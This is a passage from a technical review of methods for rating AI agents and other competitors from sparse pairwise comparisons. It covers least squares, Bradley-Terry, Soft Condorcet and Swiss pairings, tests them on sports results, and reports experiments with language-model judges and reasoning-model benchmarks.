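Osting and colleagues use a related rule that increases λ₂, the eigenvalue that is small when only a few matches connect large parts of the graph. Its eigenvector assigns each competitor a number, with loosely linked groups at opposite ends, and the rule pairs the two competitors whose numbers are furthest apart. They applied it to 8.3 million comparisons between 2,367 films, derived from users' ratings. Adding 832 selected comparisons, 0.01 per cent of the total, raised λ₂ from 154 to 333, while adding the same number of random comparisons had no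 noticeable effect. Most of the gain came from linking two groups of films that few comparisons had connected. λ₂ measures how well the schedule determines the ratings, so the increase does not prove that the film ranking became more accurate.

The same approach, applied to American college football, suggests more games between conferences, the groups in which teams play most of their games. A developer that mostly tests its own agents against each other would likewise learn most from matches against rivals' agents.

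Both rules assume that every match is equally informative, which is wrong when the results are wins and losses. Among the five agents after four matches, the largest resistance is 3, between Auk and either Dove or Egret. But Auk is already rated three points above both, and a win over Dove would halve its lead over Dove. Choosing the pair with the largest resistance tends to select distant pairs, which can be the mismatches that least squares handles badly.

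Under Bradley-Terry, Liusie and colleagues multiply the resistance by p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate of one side's chance of winning. This product is largest when p is one half. Suppose each of the ten versions in the chain is 100 Elo points stronger than the one before. The table gives the value of one more match, with a rematch between neighbours set to 1.

| Versions apart | Chance that the newer one wins | Value with equal noise | Value under Bradley-Terry |
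|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 76% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 85% | 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 95% | 5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 99% | 9 | 0.2 |

The best choice is now a pair three versions apart, while a match between the first and last versions is much less useful than another match between neighbours. A developer could therefore improve a chain by also testing each version against the one three releases earlier.

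The equal-noise rule depends only on the schedule, so an organiser can plan a whole batch of matches at once. The Bradley-Terry version requires new ratings after every result, and Liusie and colleagues warn that this may take considerably more computing time. They measured only small gains from selecting pairs for language-model judges.

### The best order for small fields

Researchers can check every connected pattern of comparisons among up to six competitors, as Szádoczki and Bozóki (2022) did in *Optimal sequences for pairwise comparisons*. They generated a million complete sets of comparisons at each of three levels of inconsistency, deleted some comparisons, and fitted least-squares ratings to the logarithms of the rest. The best pattern was the one whose ratings were closest on average to those from the complete set.

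With only n − 1 comparisons, the best pattern was always a star. With n, it was a ring. With more, competitors had as nearly as possible the same number of opponents, and the best graphs were bipartite or close to it, meaning that the competitors form two groups and play mainly against the other group. For six competitors, Szádoczki and Bozóki recommend this order:

1. Six matches that form a ring.
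2. The three matches between opposite members of the ring. There are now two groups of three, and everyone has played all members of the other group.
3. The six matches within the groups.

The order is meant for cases where the comparisons could stop at any time, for example because someone abandons a questionnaire. An AI evaluator who might run out of money has the same problem.

Adding a comparison usually improved agreement with the complete ranking more than choosing the best pattern did. Kendall's τ measures this agreement as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With four competitors and the lowest inconsistency, three comparisons gave a τ of 0.72 in a chain and 0.73 in a star. A fourth comparison raised it to 0.80 or 0.82, depending on the pattern.

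These patterns also held for real judgements. In *An experimental approach*, Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2025) had people compare six colours in all 15 pairs and used the answers of 301 of them. For each number of comparisons, the best pattern was one that had been best or second best in the simulations, and the recommended order was the same. Both studies treat the ratings from the complete set as correct, although these can also be wrong, and assume no prior knowledge of the competitors.

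A ring is no longer preferable in larger fields, because the routes around it are too long. With ten agents and ten matches, the average variance is 1.83 in a ring but 1.65 in a star with one extra match between two of its outer agents.

### Should similar agents play each other?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a match with a predictable result reveals little, which is the main reason to pair similar agents. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) makes this precise for random schedules when the aim is to rank every agent correctly. All of an agent's opponents help to place it if margins are normally distributed, but only those of similar strength do under Bradley-Terry. The number of these useful opponents depends on how closely the agents are spaced, not on the size of the field. If a hundred agents are spaced 20 Elo points apart, each has on the order of ten. Close matches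 also suit least squares, because its straight-line approximation is accurate only for small rating gaps.

But if agents play only the opponents closest to them in strength, the schedule becomes a chain, and comparisons between agents far apart in strength are imprecise. The table for the ten versions suggests a compromise, pairing opponents a few hundred Elo points apart. In games with real margins and equal noise, close matches have no such advantage, and the organiser can choose pairs by resistance alone.

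Pairing similar agents also requires some idea of how strong they are. The organiser of a Swiss tournament gets this from the results so far, and Osting and colleagues acknowledge that schedules set this way can be more informative than fixed ones. But the variance formula and the minimax bounds assume that noise in the results doesn't affect who plays whom, which is false if early results decide later pairings.

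Suppose, for example, that four equally strong agents play two rounds without ties. If the organiser fixes the four matches in advance as a ring, the squared errors of the ratings add up to 1.25 on average, as the formula predicts. In a Swiss tournament, the two winners of the first round meet in the second, and so do the two losers. The matches again form a ring, but the average total is 1.625, or 30 per cent more. An agent that was lucky in the first round meets another lucky agent, whose rating is also too high, so a second win gets too much credit. With unequal agents, the benefit of closer matches may outweigh this extra error, which simulated tournaments could test.

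When the number of matches between a pair depends on their earlier results, their average result can also be biased towards one side. Suppose that two equal agents play once, and that the organiser grants a rematch only if the first agent loses. Half the time, the first agent wins and its average result is +1. Otherwise, its average over two matches is 0 or −1 with equal probability. Its expected average is therefore +1/4, which gives it a lead of about 87 Elo points even though the agents are equal. A developer that reruns only the tests its own agent lost would create the same bias.

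An organiser can avoid both problems by pairing agents on information that isn't used to calculate the ratings, such as scores on a separate benchmark. Choosing pairs by effective resistance is also safe, because it doesn't use the results. Fixed but incomplete schedules are practical on a large scale. Csató and Bozóki point out that UEFA, European football's governing body, has used them for its most prestigious club competitions since the 2024/25 season.

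## Tests on simulated tournaments and on sports results

Most of the theory so far assumes that early results don't affect later pairings, but simulations can drop that assumption. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true strengths, generates results from them and counts how many pairs each ranking puts in the wrong order. Sports records come from real opponents, but nobody knows their true order, so researchers check whether a ranking predicts other matches or stays stable as results come in.

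### Twenty agents with most pairs missing

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, ran a simulation that is close to the problem of rating AI agents from sparse pairings. They were testing their own method, which looks for the ranking that contradicts as few results as possible. It gives each agent a rating between 0 and 100, and each result adds a penalty:

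penalty = 1 / (1 + e^(gap/τ))

The gap is the winner's rating minus the loser's, and τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 when the ratings agree with the result and close to 1 when they contradict it, so the total is a smoothed count of contradicted results. The table compares this penalty with those that a one-point win adds in least squares and in the Bradley-Terry model. The three penalties are on different scales, so only the pattern within each column matters.

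| Winner's lead in the ratings | Least squares | Bradley-Terry | Soft Condorcet (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 4 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 16 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Only least squares penalises a win by a clear favourite, which is why a win can lower the winner's rating. Soft Condorcet also limits the penalty for an upset to 1, so a single upset has little effect. The drawback is that its ratings only rank the agents and don't measure how far apart they are.

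The method takes its name from the Condorcet winner, a competitor that beats each of the others in a majority of their meetings. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the best Soft Condorcet ratings always give such a competitor the maximum rating. In one of their examples, three agents meet in five contests. Two contests end in the order A, B, C and three in the order C, A, B. C beats each rival by three to two, but Elo ranks A first because A wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and C wins 6. Least squares also ranks A first. Every pair has met five times, so the order follows the scores, which are +4 for A, +2 for C and −6 for B.

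Lanctot and colleagues simulated 20 agents with true strengths drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. The agents met in contests of four, and each agent's performance was its strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. With so little noise, the stronger of two randomly chosen agents finishes ahead about 95 per cent of the time. One schedule picked the four agents at random. The other matched agents by skill, filling each place by drawing three candidates and choosing the one closest in true strength to those already in the contest. They ran each setting 200 times.

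| Contests | Pairs that never met, random schedule | Pairs that never met, skill-matched schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 88% |
| 10 | 72% | 75% |
| 20 | 52% | 59% |
| 50 | 20% | 36% |
| 100 | 4% | 23% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 15% |

On the skill-matched schedule, Soft Condorcet put the fewest pairs in the wrong order whenever at least 59 per cent of the pairs had never met, which was the case with 20 contests or fewer. On the random schedule, it was best whenever at least 38 per cent had never met. Elo ratings, fitted to all results at once, were about as good on the random schedule but worse on the skill-matched one. The Borda count, which gives an agent points for every rival it finishes ahead of, and approval voting were among the worst methods, especially on the skill-matched schedule. Both methods reward agents for appearing often and don't adjust for the strength of their opponents.

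The tests did not include least squares. Elo is the most similar method tested, because both use only the schedule and the scores, so Elo's weaker results under skill-matching are a reason for caution about least squares. But the two methods differ most for agents that have won or lost every comparison, and sparse data contains many such agents.

The sparsest settings are also a weak test of correcting for opponents. Linking 20 agents takes at least seven four-agent contests, so after five contests the comparison graph is never connected and least squares has no unique answer. After ten random contests, about two agents on average have not played at all. Soft Condorcet leaves such an agent at its starting rating of 50, the middle of the scale, which is a sensible guess but isn't based on any results. Each simulated agent had a single strength, so any circular results were due to luck. The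 skill-matched schedule used the true strengths, which a real organiser doesn't know.

### A test on 31,049 games of Diplomacy

Lanctot and colleagues also tested their method on human players of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and form alliances. Their data covered 31,049 games that 52,958 people played on one website between 2008 and 2019. Each person played about four games on average, so fewer than one in 2,000 pairs of players can have met.

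They fitted ratings to 28,049 games and predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits. A game with seven players has 21 pairs, so guessing gets 10.5 of them wrong on average. The results were:

| Method | Pairs wrong per game | Share of pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Condorcet, variant with a convex penalty | 8.05 | 61.7% |
| Soft Condorcet | 8.10 | 61.4% |
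| Elo | 8.34 | 60.3% |
| Copeland, the best voting method | 8.34 | 60.3% |
| Plurality voting | 8.57 | 59.2% |

The advantage over Elo is less than one and a half percentage points, and part of it may come from how the stopping point was chosen. The error of the Soft Condorcet ratings fell during fitting and then rose, probably because the ratings began to fit noise. The figures above are the lowest errors on the test games. A stricter comparison would have used separate games to decide when to stop fitting.

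With about four games per player, even the best method was right only about six times in ten. An evaluator with thousands of agents and a handful of matches for each can expect a similarly rough ranking. Diplomacy is also an unusual source of paired comparisons because one player can finish ahead of another with an ally's help.

### Swiss and random pairings

Many language models learn from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two outputs. The usual practice is to pair outputs at random and fit a Bradley-Terry model. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared ways of choosing the pairs. They simulated 100 items whose true values had a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, and measured the correlation between the estimated and true values.

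With about 550 comparisons, they found this order:

1. Elo ratings from Swiss pairings.
2. Bradley-Terry ratings from random pairings.
3. Elo ratings from random pairings.

Since the Elo updates are the same in the first and last cases, the Swiss pairings must account for the improvement. Any bias from letting early results decide later pairings was evidently smaller than the benefit of closer matches. But the study neither fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the Swiss results nor included least squares, so it can't show which rating method an organiser should use after a Swiss tournament. Switching from random to Swiss pairings halfway did not beat Bradley-Terry with random pairings.

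Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's best method was a Swiss variant that pairs items whose comparison is hardest to predict, by maximising p(1 − p), where p is one item's chance of winning. In runs with 100 random seeds and between 500 and 20,000 comparisons, Bradley-Terry with random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it. The saving is hard to state exactly because they report that the variant needed around 550 comparisons in one experiment and just under 2,500 on average in the other. They also report that it beat ratings from all 4,950 pairs, but those ratings came from win counts or Elo updates, so part of the difference may be due to the rating method. A Swiss schedule needs results from one round before the next can start, whereas an evaluator can prepare random pairs in advance.

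Csató and Sziklai simulated Swiss tournaments between chess teams, with 40,000 runs for each design. The tournaments ranked teams by points, with a tie-break based on opponents' strength. In one set-up, 15 teams were equally strong and the sixteenth was 100 Elo points better. The stronger team won 71.5 per cent of its matches, tied 18.4 per cent and lost 10.1 per cent. Extra rounds made it more likely to finish first, but with diminishing returns. At one point, as its chance of finishing first rose from 67 to 71 per cent, the risk that first place would be settled before the last round rose from 3.3 to more than 5.6 per cent. A small Swiss tournament can therefore easily fail to rank the best agent first, even when that agent is clearly better than the rest.

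In these simulations, rankings based on the points won on all four boards were more accurate than rankings based only on match results, when the chance of a decisive last round was the same. This agrees with the theory that margins carry more information than wins, although again the test did not involve least squares.

### Adaptive pairing can exaggerate reliability

Education researchers have studied a closely related problem. In comparative judgement, teachers decide which of two essays is better, and software turns their decisions into a scale. Adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays that seem similar in quality so far, much like a Swiss tournament. A common measure of how far to trust the scale is

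reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the ratings)

A value of 1 means that all the differences between ratings are real, and 0 means they are all noise. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes a dispute over this measure. Some studies had reported very high reliability for adaptive judging, but Bramley concluded from simulations that the adaptive pairing itself had inflated the figures. The software's developers then modified their algorithm.

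The four equally strong agents from the previous section show how this happens. With fixed matches, the squares of their least-squares ratings add up to 1.25 on average. The variance formula also gives 1.25, so the apparent reliability is 0, which is correct. In the Swiss tournament, the squares add up to 1.625 on average, but the formula still gives 1.25 because it depends only on the schedule. The apparent reliability is then 1 − 1.25/1.625 = 0.23, although the agents are equally strong.

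According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), adaptive judging and Swiss tournaments can "dramatically accentuate" the bias in estimated strengths, and current penalties on extreme ratings don't correct it. The company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive because of concerns about such bias. No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

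This does not contradict the simulation by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, because adaptive pairing can bring the ratings closer to the truth and still make them look more reliable than they are. An organiser who uses a Swiss schedule for AI agents could pair some matches at random, leave them out of the ratings, and check how well the ratings predict their results.

### Two chess championships

Turning to real results, Csató tested least squares on the two nine-round chess championships mentioned earlier, the European team events of 2011 and 2013. The official ranking gave two points for winning a match and one for a tie, and considered opponents only to break ties. Some teams moved a long way under least squares:

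| Team | Official place | Least-squares place |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2011 | 19 | 10 |
| Lithuania, 2011 | 33 | 24 |
| Serbia, 2011 | 12 | 21 |
| Georgia, 2011 | 13 | 27 |
| Slovenia, 2013 | 21 | 13 |
| Netherlands, 2013 | 11 | 17 |

France won three and tied three of its first six matches in 2011, so the Swiss system gave it strong opponents, and it lost the last three. Georgia finished 13th without meeting any team that finished above it. A team that starts badly and recovers gets easier opponents than one that starts well and fades, even if both end with the same number of points. In 2013, the least-squares correction also changed the winner, putting France ahead of undefeated Azerbaijan because France had a harder schedule.

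Csató compared least squares with the official ranking and with generalized row sums, which correct less strongly for opponents. The tests gave mixed results:

- **Prediction.** The ranking by the players' Elo ratings before the tournament was best at predicting the remaining matches. For the next round alone, the methods did equally well.
- **Fit to past matches.** Least squares had the fewest points won by lower-ranked teams against higher-ranked ones, but the difference may not be statistically significant.
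- **Stability.** In 2011, the least-squares ranking changed least from one round to the next. In 2013, the advantage was less clear and did not hold in the early rounds.
- **Margins or wins.** In 2011, switching from match results to board points reversed 41 of the 703 pairs under least squares. Under the generalized row sum closest to a plain score, it reversed 108.

Csató recommends least squares based on the last three tests. He gives little weight to prediction, because a tournament would be pointless if its ranking only reflected the strength that players had beforehand. But an evaluator of AI agents usually runs matches to measure strength, so prediction matters most, and least squares showed no advantage there. A good fit to the matches used for the ratings is weaker evidence, since least-squares ratings are calculated to fit those matches. Stability is weaker evidence still, because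 a ranking that never changed would be perfectly stable even if it were wrong.

The success of the pre-tournament ranking suggests that nine matches can't replace a long record. For a new AI agent, scores on other tests may also predict its results better than its first few matches do.

### Eight opponents each in the Champions League

The Champions League, European football's most prestigious club competition, now has a similar schedule. In the 2024/25 league phase, 36 teams each played eight opponents, so 144 of 630 possible pairs met. The organisers divided the teams into four groups by past success, and each team played two from every group. Csató, Devriesere and colleagues (2025) found in *Ranking matters* that the schedules were still unequal. Aston Villa's opponents had collected 65 points in their other matches, while Real Madrid's had collected 99.

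They ranked the teams again with several methods, including Colley's and the generalized row sum as ε grows without limit, which gives the least-squares order. The top eight teams went straight to the last 16, and teams below 24th place were eliminated.

| Team | Points | Official place | Colley | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aston Villa | 16 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Atalanta | 15 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
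| Real Madrid | 15 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Monaco | 13 | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Celtic | 12 | 21 | 25 | 25 |
| GNK Dinamo | 11 | 25 | 22 | 21 |

Least squares would have replaced Aston Villa with Real Madrid in the top eight, and Celtic with Dinamo Zagreb in the top 24. The top three would have stayed the same, and 11 of the 12 eliminated teams would still have been eliminated. The correction made a large difference only in the middle of the table, where a few points separated many teams.

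Colley's system moved Aston Villa, Atalanta and Real Madrid the other way. Part of the reason may be that Colley counts a tie as half a win, whereas the least-squares ranking used football's rule of three points for a win and one for a tie. When agents often tie, the value of a tie could decide who ranks higher, so the evaluator has to choose it before the results come in.

Csató and colleagues contrast this with the European football leagues that the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted in 2020. These leagues had 18 to 20 teams and had played 25 to 29 rounds, and the strength of the correction for opponents hardly affected the order. Because all reasonable methods give almost the same ranking in a nearly complete league, such leagues provide little evidence about which method suits sparse evaluations of AI agents. The Champions League comparison shows that the methods disagree, but it includes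 no later matches that could show which of them was right.

### Predicting matches between teams

American college basketball results are as sparse as many agent evaluations. In *A Computationally Intensive Ranking System for Paired Comparison Data*, Beaudoin and Swartz studied 5,948 matches among 351 teams in the 2015/16 season. Only 3,918 of the 61,425 possible pairs (6.4 per cent) met. That is close to the 7 per cent for a hundred agents with seven opponents each, but the teams played about 34 matches each. Another 55 per cent of the pairs had a common opponent, and a chain of one or two further teams linked the rest.

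They checked how often five rankings predicted the winner, after allowing for home advantage, over five seasons. Each ranking used only earlier matches, and most of the seven test periods in a season had about 500 matches:

| Ranking | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Pomeroy | 69.6% |
| Massey | 69.4% |
| Beaudoin and Swartz | 69.2% |
| Bihl | 68.7% |
| RPI, the ratings percentage index | 67.8% |

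The Pomeroy figure covers only three of the five seasons. "Massey" here means the ratings published on Massey's website, which use a proprietary method rather than plain least squares. The best and worst systems differ by less than two percentage points. Upsets are common in sport, so even a much better ranking may predict only slightly more games correctly.

Beaudoin and Swartz therefore also simulated ten seasons with the real schedule and known strengths. Game margins were normally distributed around the true difference in strength between the two teams, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. When the best team was 52.5 points stronger than the worst, their method misplaced teams by 9.1 places on average, and the Bradley-Terry model by 11.7. When the best team was 35 points stronger, the errors were 12.7 and 13.2 places, too close to show a clear difference.

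The study's method searches for the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences, including indirect ones, which it gets by comparing the margins of two teams that have not met against their common opponents. The Bradley-Terry ratings used only wins and losses, so some of the method's advantage over them may come from the margins. The simulated margins had additive strengths and equal noise, exactly as least-squares theory assumes. Least squares on those margins would therefore have been the natural comparison, but the study did not include it.

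*Ranking rankings* (Barrow, Drayer and colleagues, 2013) compared eight methods on a much larger set of records, covering 32 seasons of professional basketball, 112 of baseball, 22 of college basketball and 56 of college football. Each method had one version that used wins and losses and another that used score margins. The test split every season into 20 parts and predicted each part from the other 19. No method was best everywhere, but the versions that used margins usually predicted better.

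Splitting a season this way lets later matches help predict earlier ones, which hides the effect of changes in strength. Real teams improve, tire and lose players to injury, so old results gradually become less relevant. For national football teams, which meet rarely and change their players over the years, Lasek (2013) found that a version of Elo predicted matches best. Several other methods also predicted better than the official FIFA ranking of the time, and FIFA adopted an Elo-based system in 2018. In principle, if a model's weights, tools and instructions stay the same, a match from last year is as informative as one from last week, so there is less reason to prefer a rating that favours recent results.

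### Fifty years of tennis champions

*Preference modelling with a graph theoretic approach* (Szádoczki, 2024) includes a study of the 28 women who reached first place in the tennis world ranking between 1973 and August 2022. They were never all active at the same time, and only 192 of the 378 possible pairs had played each other. Evonne Goolagong had played just three of the others, and four matches separated her from Iga Świątek in the comparison graph. Removing Chris Evert, Martina Navratilova and Steffi Graf would disconnect the graph.

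The study fitted least-squares ratings to the logarithms of the win-loss ratios. Serena Williams, Graf and Navratilova had the highest ratings. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.96 with the plain win-loss ratios and 0.86 with Bradley-Terry. The second figure was lower mainly because several earlier players ranked much higher under Bradley-Terry.

The study's treatment of short records may have contributed to the difference. It moved a pair's win-loss ratio towards 1 if the pair had played few matches. If the busiest pair had met 80 times, for example, a record of three wins and one loss would change from a ratio of 3 to 3^(4/80), or about 1.06, and would count as strong evidence that the players were almost equal. Weighted least squares would instead give the pair a small weight, treating the record as weak evidence that one player was better. An evaluator of AI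 agents should prefer the weights, especially when only a few matches link old and new models.

The ranking also depended on which players were included. Monica Seles ranked 11th of 28, but she came first of 19 when the top nine players were removed and last of 19 when the bottom nine were removed. Each removal dropped a different part of her record. But when the study started with 11 recent players and added earlier ones one at a time, most additions reversed the order of only one or two pairs. The larger changes involved players with few links to those already included. Navratilova, for example, moved a lot at first because she had played only one match against the players included when she was added.

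The 192 recorded pairs contained 83 circular triads, including one among Justine Henin, Lindsay Davenport and Venus Williams. The standard test for circularity requires a complete schedule, so for pairs that had never met, the study counted the player with the higher least-squares rating as the winner. The completed table had 315 circular triads out of a possible 910, which the study concluded was not a significant number.

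That conclusion goes too far. The test compares the results with coin tosses between equal players, which would give 819 circular triads on average. Finding far fewer shows that the players differ in strength, but it doesn't rule out real cycles among some of them. Almost half of the pairs also had invented results that agreed with the ranking by construction. An evaluator who fills in missing results between AI agents in the same way will make the agents' results look less circular than the played matches can establish.

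## Experiments that remove pairs from language-model comparisons

With language models, unlike with past tennis results, an experimenter can have a judge compare every pair, hide most of the judgements, and check how well ratings from the rest recover the ranking. Liusie and colleagues, whose rule for choosing the next match appeared earlier, ran such an experiment on texts. One of their methods is least squares under another name, so their study comes closest to a direct test of least squares on sparse comparisons.

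### The Gaussian expert is least squares

A language model that has to answer "A" or "B" assigns a probability to each answer. Instead of recording only the winner, Liusie and colleagues keep p, the probability of "A" divided by the probability of "A" or "B". They call each comparison an expert, by which they mean a probability distribution for the gap qᵢ − qⱼ between the two texts. The Gaussian expert is a bell curve centred on α(p − β), with the same variance σ² for every comparison. Multiplying the curves for all comparisons gives a quantity proportional to

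exp(−Σ (α(p − β) − (qᵢ − qⱼ))² / (2σ²))

This is largest when the sum is smallest. If y stands for α(p − β), the sum is Σ (y − (qᵢ − qⱼ))², which is the total squared error that least-squares ratings minimise. The matrix in their solution is the Laplacian with 1 added to one diagonal entry. The added 1 only fixes the overall level of the ratings.

With α = 2 and β = 1/2, y equals 2p − 1, so a certain win counts as +1, a toss-up as 0, and a 75 per cent chance of winning as +0.5. Changing α stretches the scale without affecting the order. Liusie and colleagues also tested a "hard" variant that rounds every p to 0 or 1, which makes it ordinary least squares on wins and losses.

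### Sixteen summaries and a fifth of the comparisons

The main test used 100 articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Five small language models judged every pair of summaries in both orders, which makes 240 comparisons per article. Liusie and colleagues drew 48 of these at random, covering 24 of the 120 pairs in both orders, so each summary was compared with three others on average. They then fitted ratings and measured the rank correlation with the human ratings. They repeated the draw 100 times.

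The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100, for the judge FlanT5-3B and as an average over all five judges.

| Method | Input | FlanT5-3B, 48 comparisons | FlanT5-3B, all 240 | Five judges, 48 comparisons | Five judges, all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | Wins | 34.1 | 43.6 | 29.5 | 37.8 |
| Least squares | Wins | 34.9 | 43.4 | 30.3 | 37.6 |
| Bradley-Terry | Wins | 36.6 | 43.6 | 31.7 | 37.8 |
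| Average probability | Probabilities | 38.4 | 44.3 | 32.4 | 38.0 |
| Least squares | Probabilities | 42.4 | 44.3 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, extended | Probabilities | 42.6 | 44.3 | 35.8 | 38.0 |

With FlanT5-3B, least squares on probabilities came within two points of the full set while using a fifth of the comparisons. The win ratio fell short by almost ten. When all 240 comparisons are available, the choice of method hardly matters, because least squares then ranks by score. (The gap of 0.2 between the win ratio and least squares on wins probably comes from the handling of tied ratings.)

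Least squares alone accounts for less than half of the improvement from 34.1 to 42.4. Replacing a simple average with least squares, which corrects for opponents, added only 0.8 points when the input was wins and 4.0 when it was probabilities. Replacing wins with probabilities added 4.3 points to the simple average and 7.5 to least squares. Each change adds more when combined with the other, as the theory would suggest. Least squares treats a result as a distance, and a probability contains some information about distance, whereas a win shows only which text was better.

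The rows for wins matter most for AI agents, because a match usually ends in a win or a loss. In those rows, least squares scored less than one point above the win ratio with every judge, and between 0.9 and 1.7 points below Bradley-Terry. The Bradley-Terry fit included a small prior, a fifteenth of a win for each side of a comparison, which may explain part of its advantage. Colley's system, which adds imaginary ties to least squares, would have been a fairer comparison with Bradley-Terry.

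The same pattern appeared in a second data set, with six replies to each of 60 dialogues. When only 18 of the 30 comparisons were used, the average correlation over the five judges was 40.2 for the win ratio, 40.7 for least squares on wins, 40.9 for Bradley-Terry and 43.2 for least squares on probabilities.

An evaluator of agents can get something like a probability by having each pair play many times and taking the share of wins. Whether least squares then works as well depends on how that share relates to the difference in strength. Liusie and colleagues checked this relationship for their judges and found that the average gap between the human ratings grew roughly linearly with the judge's probability p, while the spread of the gap stayed about constant. Both assumptions of the Gaussian expert were therefore reasonable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the line would bend at large gaps.

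There are other reasons not to apply the figures to agents. The study ranked texts, which don't change between comparisons, whereas an agent's play can vary from match to match. The judges were versions of FlanT5, Mistral and Llama 2 with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Even with every comparison included, the highest correlation with the human ratings was only 0.44 for the summaries and 0.58 for the dialogue replies. A better judge should raise those correlations, but if its probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, the advantage of using them will shrink.

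### Chosen pairs, biased judges and a thousand stories

Liusie and colleagues also replaced the random pairs with pairs chosen in advance by effective resistance. With 48 comparisons, this raised the correlation for least squares on probabilities by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the judge. The correlation for the win ratio rose more, by 1.4 to 1.9 points, perhaps because the chosen pairs spread the comparisons more evenly over the summaries. The benefit disappeared as the number of comparisons grew. Choosing pairs well requires no extra comparisons, so an organiser may as well do it, but the gains are much smaller than those from richer results.

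Some judges favoured whichever text came first. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave the first text an average probability of winning of 78 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for Mistral. Setting β to the judge's average instead of 1/2 subtracts this advantage from every result, much as Massey subtracts home advantage. With that correction, judging each pair in one order worked about as well as judging it in both, so the evaluator could use the second comparison for a new pair. The correction would also suit games with a first-player advantage, provided the advantage is similar for every pair.

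Two further data sets were much larger, with 1,056 stories and 658 reading-comprehension questions. Most of the figures reported for them are for the extended Bradley-Terry method. When Mistral judged the stories' complexity, this method's correlation was 49.9 with five comparisons per story and 51.0 with fifty, while the correlation for average probability rose from 47.3 to 50.7. Five comparisons per story are about half a per cent of what a round robin would need, so very sparse schedules can work in large fields when the judge provides probabilities.

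Least squares often did about as well, but its correlations could be poor when there were very few comparisons. A likely cause is that too few comparisons linked some groups of texts to the rest. Connecting about a thousand texts through random pairs takes roughly ln 1,000, or seven, opponents per text. Near or below that number, a whole group's ratings relative to the other texts can depend on a single comparison.

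### When every model answers the same questions

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison with an apparently much stronger result for least squares. It applied 72 ranking methods to 20 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model attempted every question 80 times in four Olympiad-style mathematics benchmarks of 30 questions each. The reference ranking ordered the models by mean accuracy over all attempts. HodgeRank, which uses least-squares ratings, matched this ranking perfectly on two of the benchmarks, HMMT'25 and BrUMO'25.

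The match follows from algebra if HodgeRank's inputs are differences in win rates. Let Rᵢ be 1 if model i solves a question on a given attempt and 0 if it fails. Model i beats model j when it alone solves the question, and the two tie when both succeed or both fail. There are four cases:

| Model i | Model j | Result for i | Rᵢ − Rⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves | Fails | +1 | 1 |
| Fails | Solves | −1 | −1 |
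| Solves | Solves | 0 | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | 0 | 0 |

The result is always Rᵢ − Rⱼ. If aᵢ is model i's mean accuracy, the average result over all questions and attempts is therefore

average result of i against j = aᵢ − aⱼ

Ratings equal to each model's accuracy minus the field's average fit all these averages without error. Least squares must find them, and it must rank the models by accuracy. There can be no cycles in the averages either, since differences between accuracies add up to zero around any loop. (Logarithms of the odds would not fit exactly.)

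If every model had answered all the questions, a chain of 19 pairs linking the 20 models would give the same ratings as all 190 pairs. But removing the other pairs saves no work, because each model still has to answer every question, and the comparisons only subtract results the evaluator already has.

The identity fails when different pairs meet on different questions. Suppose that three models face three questions. Auk solves only the first, Bittern only the second and Crane only the third, so all three have the same accuracy. If every pair meets on every question, each pair has one win for each side and one tie, and the ratings are equal. Now let each pair meet on only one question:

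- On the first question, Auk beats Bittern.
- On the second, Bittern beats Crane.
- On the third, Crane beats Auk.

The choice of questions has created a circular triad among three equally accurate models, in which each model beats one of the others and loses to the other. Removing any one match hides the cycle, and least squares then ranks the three from first to last. An evaluator with sparse matches can avoid this error by using the same tasks for every pair, or at least by giving each pair many randomly chosen tasks.

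Hariri and colleagues distinguish their complete data from the sparse comparisons on a site like Arena. With complete data, most methods also produced similar rankings. Depending on the benchmark, between 19 and 34 of the other 71 methods gave exactly the reference ranking, and the average Kendall's τ with that ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95.

Noise in the answers was a larger problem than the choice of method. With one attempt at each question instead of 80, ranking by mean accuracy had an average τ of 0.79 with the full ranking on HMMT'25. Least squares would have done equally well, since the algebra also holds for a single attempt. The average τ rose to 0.87 on the 120 questions in all four benchmarks combined.

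### Cycles in the judgements of language models

A language-model judge can produce a circular triad even when all three answers respond to the same question. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models compare all six pairs in sets of four answers. Depending on the model, between 5 and 9 per cent of the sets contained at least one cycle, for example 5.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 62.5 per cent of the sets, because only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes are consistent with a ranking of the four answers.

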